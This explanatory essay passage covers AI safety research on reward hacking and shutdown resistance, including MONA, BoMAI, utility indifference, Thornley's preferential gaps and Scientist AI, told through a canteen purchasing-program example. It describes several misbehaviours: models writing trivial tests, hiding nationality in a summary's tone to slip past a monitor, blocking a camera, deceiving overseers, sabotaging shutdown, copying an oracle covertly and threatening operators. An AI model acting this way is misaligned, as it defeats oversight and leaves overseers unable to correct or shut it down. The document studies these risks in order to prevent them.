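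Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its current situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. The incentive to influence approval is a weakness, because MONA doesn't prevent deception that increases reward or approval within a single step. If the program writes to the buyer about Friday's shutdown and the buyer grades that message, the program can get a better grade by exaggerating the harm the shutdown would do.

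### How MONA performed

The experiments concern reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers don't want. MONA targets hacks that take several steps, where an early step is useful only because of a later one. Protecting an oracle today to get next month's forecasts has the same structure, although none of the experiments involved an oracle.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that earned reward for passing them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which later rewards also reinforce earlier actions, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that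 returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward during training but did better on separate, thorough tests. Farquhar and colleagues had told both models to act as bad programmers because Gemini was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for that decision and −1 for the other, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

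The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never caught it. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

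The result depended on where the approval came from. In one version, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model make the loan decision from each summary, and based the approval on the outcome. The hacking returned, because the agent learned to pass nationality to the fixed model through the tone of its summaries. The canteen company would face the same problem if its buyers based their approval on how much the program had saved by the end of the year. Any method of keeping the oracle, including sabotage, would then earn approval.

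The third experiment used a much simpler agent, which had to push one box into a hole on a 4 × 4 grid. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so the agent could score twice by blocking the camera first. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the first two rows below from the original data and added the third from his own trial.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
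|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

A perfect overseer knows how valuable each move is to an agent that does the job properly. Heath replaced it with simple statistical models that had to learn to recognise good and bad behaviour from examples. His agent never hacked but rarely did the job either. He trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. As he points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so his result provides little evidence about whether MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer.

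Engineers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. In the grid, agents with longer horizons hacked more often but also tended to do better when the approval scores were unreliable. A canteen program that counted the next four decisions would value access to its oracle at 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and would give up 0.4 to remove the 25% risk.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA reduces performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They propose MONA for future systems whose plans people can't follow, and don't recommend it for current systems, whose reward hacking people can usually detect and correct.

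### Short-sighted training can produce far-sighted behaviour

Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own past self. Defecting earns more now, but cooperating leaves the agent better off in the next round. An agent with a γ of 0 should therefore always defect.

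Basic learning algorithms passed the test. Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, sometimes failed. So did population-based training, which trains several agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each agent ignores later rewards, but those rewards still affect which agents are copied, because an agent that cooperated earlier has a higher score by the time the agents are compared.

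The canteen company could make this mistake without noticing. Suppose it trains ten purchasing programs and grades each order only on that week's savings, but every quarter replaces the programs that spent the most with copies of those that spent the least. A program that happened to protect its oracle in January will have spent less by March, so the company will copy it, even though no weekly grade rewarded it for protecting the oracle.

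Krueger and colleagues suggest moving agents between separate copies of the environment, so that none stays long enough to benefit from the later effects of its own actions. The company could move each program to a different canteen every week. A program that protected one canteen's oracle would then be helping the next program there instead of itself. The technique worked in their simple tests but not in their simulation of a content recommendation system, so the company would still have to check how its programs behaved.

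### The agent in a sealed room

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) combines a short-sighted reward with a physical barrier. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all remaining rewards in that episode are 0.

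BoMAI tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room, and by then it has received all of that reward. It therefore gains nothing from taking control of anything outside.

As the canteen company's oracle, BoMAI would have no reason to get Friday's shutdown cancelled if that required the operator to visit the IT department. But the purchasing program, outside the room, would still value access at 8. Putting the program in the room instead would only remove its reason to keep the oracle for later episodes. If each episode covered five orders, an oracle in the room would be worth up to 2 to the program, which would have a reason to protect it until the fifth answer arrived.

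The room also creates a new conflict, because BoMAI loses any remaining rewards if the door opens early. If three rewards of up to 1 each remain, it could lose as much as 3, so it has a reason to keep the operator inside until the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues consider a more serious version, in which BoMAI threatens to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. They think such a threat would be hard to make credible, since the operator could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving.

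*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), a first version of the work, already raises another worry. The computer stores BoMAI's rewards in memory, which can be changed. BoMAI might trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later alters the stored rewards. If BoMAI believed the altered number was its true reward, the outside world would matter to it after all.

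The proposed solution is to make BoMAI favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model that keeps track of the outside world while the door is shut needs extra memory, so BoMAI should come to prefer models in which the outside world stands still until the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a severe enough penalty on memory, BoMAI will very probably settle on models in which its actions can't influence its rewards through the outside world. The proof assumes that accurate models without this property always need more memory. The evidence for that assumption is thin and comes from a comparison of ten simulated control tasks, in which agents tended to use larger neural networks for more complex tasks.

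The guarantee also applies only eventually, and nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. The proof shows that such an agent is possible in principle, under assumptions people can examine.

Forecasts would still pose a practical difficulty, because the operator has to reward an answer before leaving the room but finds out only afterwards whether the lorry was late. BoMAI therefore has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest putting two opposing agents in the room to debate each question, or asking in a later episode for the best argument against an earlier answer. Another variant tries to make the operator's own forecasts as accurate as possible, judged by BoMAI's predictions of what will happen.

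### Paying the program for its loss

Stuart Armstrong's idea of utility indifference keeps the agent's long-term goal and cancels only its interest in one event. If that event happens, the agent's score rises by exactly as much as the event lowers it. The payment isn't money, just a number that engineers add to the program's utility. For the loss of an oracle, the payment is

*c* = E[*U* | oracle kept] − E[*U* | oracle lost]

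The canteen program expects a total of 18 with its oracle and 10 without it, so *c* is 8. With a 25% risk of shutdown, it now expects 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × (10 + 8) = 18. It would expect the same total without the risk, so it gains nothing by removing it. Adding *c* lowers the value of arguing its case from 0.7 to −0.1 and the value of sabotage from 0.3 to −1.7, because only the downsides of each action are left. More decisions would increase *c* as well as the loss from shutdown, so higher stakes no longer make sabotage more attractive.

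The reward for shutdown has to be exactly right, because the program still resists shutdown if the reward is too small and tries to cause it if the reward is too large.

| Payment for losing the oracle | Value to the program of removing the 25% risk | Value to the program of making the loss certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −6 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The right amount of compensation also changes over time. With ten decisions left, access is worth 4, so a program that would still receive 8 for losing its oracle would come out 4 ahead. If the oracle's accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, access over 20 decisions is worth 8.2, so the program again has a small reason to resist. Engineers would have to recalculate the compensation constantly, using the program's own estimate of what the oracle is worth, even if that estimate is wrong.

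A correctly compensated program also has no reason to protect the erasure mechanism, because it gains nothing by repairing the software that erases the oracle. If it could gain 0.05 by deleting that software to free up disk space, it would. Thornley notes that, on an influential account, a correctable agent must repair its own shutdown button, and utility indifference doesn't make an agent do this. The company itself would have to maintain the mechanism.

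The payment also doesn't stop the program from looking for a replacement. After a one-answer oracle is gone, a replacement would be worth 7.6 over the other 19 decisions. If it costs 2, the program gains 5.6 by getting one. The payment that exactly makes up for the erasure is then only 2, because the program can recover the rest of the loss. If the engineers overlook this and pay 7.6, the program profits from the erasure.

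Engineers could instead give the program a reward of 0.4 for every decision it has to make without an oracle. A replacement oracle would then add 0.4 per decision, but the program would lose the same amount in rewards, so it would have no reason to get one. This scheme works only if the company can tell whether the program really has no oracle, because a program with a hidden copy could collect the rewards and still use the forecasts.

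The same method can change an oracle that wants to survive, such as the earlier one that valued a correct answer at 1 and survival at 10. If it gets a reward of 10 for being destroyed, an honest answer is worth 1 + 10 = 11, while trying to escape is worth 10 whether it succeeds or fails, so the oracle answers honestly.

### Preferences only between equal lengths

Exact payments are fragile because an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes will prefer whichever one improves slightly. Thornley contrasts this with a preferential gap, in which an agent has no preference between two options and a small improvement to one doesn't change that. For example, someone with no preference between working as a chef and working as a pilot may still have no preference if the chef's salary goes up by £10.

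Thornley uses such gaps in his solution to the shutdown problem. A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions until an agent is shut down. In his proposal, the agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Suppose engineers might shut down the canteen program itself after ten weeks or after 20. The program prefers saving £5,000 in ten weeks to saving £4,000 in ten weeks. But it has no preference between any ten-week trajectory and any 20-week one, even if the longer one saves a million pounds.

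"No preference" here means that the agent chooses at random, so it might resist a shutdown if each action led to one certain length. In practice, allowing and resisting a shutdown usually both leave some chance of every length. Thornley shows that, given some further conditions, the agent will then act as if it couldn't affect when it will be shut down, and will compare its options at each length separately. Spending £100 to delay a shutdown would leave it with £100 less at every length, so it won't do that.

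Ordinary training tends to produce an agent that always takes the same action in the same situation. To get random choices, Thornley's method gives the agent less reward each time it repeats a length and prevents it from seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. The agent then does best by choosing a length at random and performing well at whichever length it gets. Thornley and his co-authors trained some simple reinforcement learning agents this way and report that the method worked well. Those agents were far simpler than a program that could plan to disable a shutdown, so the result mainly shows that these preferences can be trained.

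The proposal concerns an agent's own shutdown, so applying it to the loss of a tool is an inference. One obvious way to do this is to define "length" as the number of decisions before the oracle disappears. In the 20-decision example, the oracle disappears either before the first decision or not at all. Suppose the program can spend 0.5 on protecting the oracle or on making a hidden copy.

| Action | Total if the original oracle goes at the start | Total if it lasts for all 20 decisions |
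|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 18 |
| Protect the oracle | 9.5 | 17.5 |
| Make a hidden copy | 17.5 | 17.5 |

Protecting the oracle is worse than doing nothing in both columns, so the extension does stop the program from interfering with the shutdown. But the program still makes a hidden copy. The copy raises the total by 7.5 if the original is lost and lowers it by only 0.5 if the original stays. With a 25% risk of losing the original, making the copy raises the expected total from 16 to 17.5.

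The difference is that the program keeps making decisions after it loses a tool, but not after it is shut down. If decisions were counted until the program lost access to every comparable oracle, it would have no reason to make a copy, because a copy would only extend the count. But engineers would have to define "comparable oracle", which is as difficult as deciding what to erase. If they defined it too broadly, the program might also stop improving its own forecasts, since good enough forecasts would count as access to an oracle.

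### An oracle that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, an oracle without goals, and describe safeguards against hidden goals and unwanted influence. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, the oracle could predict what would happen in an imaginary world where it doesn't exist or has no influence, similar to a counterfactual oracle. A second copy could withhold an answer that would have an unacceptable effect, such as swaying an election. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring Scientist AI's answers closer to the correct probabilities, but argue that more computing power tends to make current systems more prone to deception.

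Even if Scientist AI has no goals, the purchasing program still does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a user can also build an agent around the predictor by acting on each answer and reporting what happened before asking again. The paper proposes addressing this with a combination of technical safeguards, security and law.

Readers of a forum post about the paper disagreed about how much this matters. One objected that the line between agents and predictors is too sharp, because a system that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays its top-rated move, although the system itself has not changed.

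Another reader replied that powerful agents are worrying because they choose their outputs to bring about certain results, even if people try to prevent those results. If people responded differently, such an agent would change its outputs to get the same result. An oracle picks its answer because it is true, so it would give the same answer however people responded. This reader set aside self-fulfilling predictions, where the answer and the response depend on each other.

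The reply is convincing for a question like "Will Thursday's lorry be late?" If the oracle puts the chance at 70%, it gives that answer whether or not the program then orders locally. The reply is less convincing for "Which plan will keep food spending lowest this year?" A truthful answer has to name the plan that would have that effect, and that plan may include a step that keeps the oracle running, like the email to the finance director. So Bengio and colleagues could be right about their predictor, and the canteen company could still end up with a system that resists shutdowns.

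A third reader suggested that if a predictor needs more computing power than an agent to reach the same ability, some of the safety gained from the training method may be lost, because a larger system may be more likely to develop goals. The reader thought settling this might require experiments.

Scientist AI can restrain the program more directly as a guardrail, which the company could use to block any proposed action that seems likely to interfere with a shutdown. The program would still want to keep the oracle, but it would be less likely to succeed. Suppose the guardrail stops 95% of sabotage attempts. In the 20-decision example, an attempt would then be worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 it takes in effort. With 100 decisions left, an attempt would be worth 0.5, which is more than the effort, so the company would still need a penalty for attempts that the guardrail catches.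 The company would also have to run the guardrail separately from the oracle that it plans to switch off on Friday.
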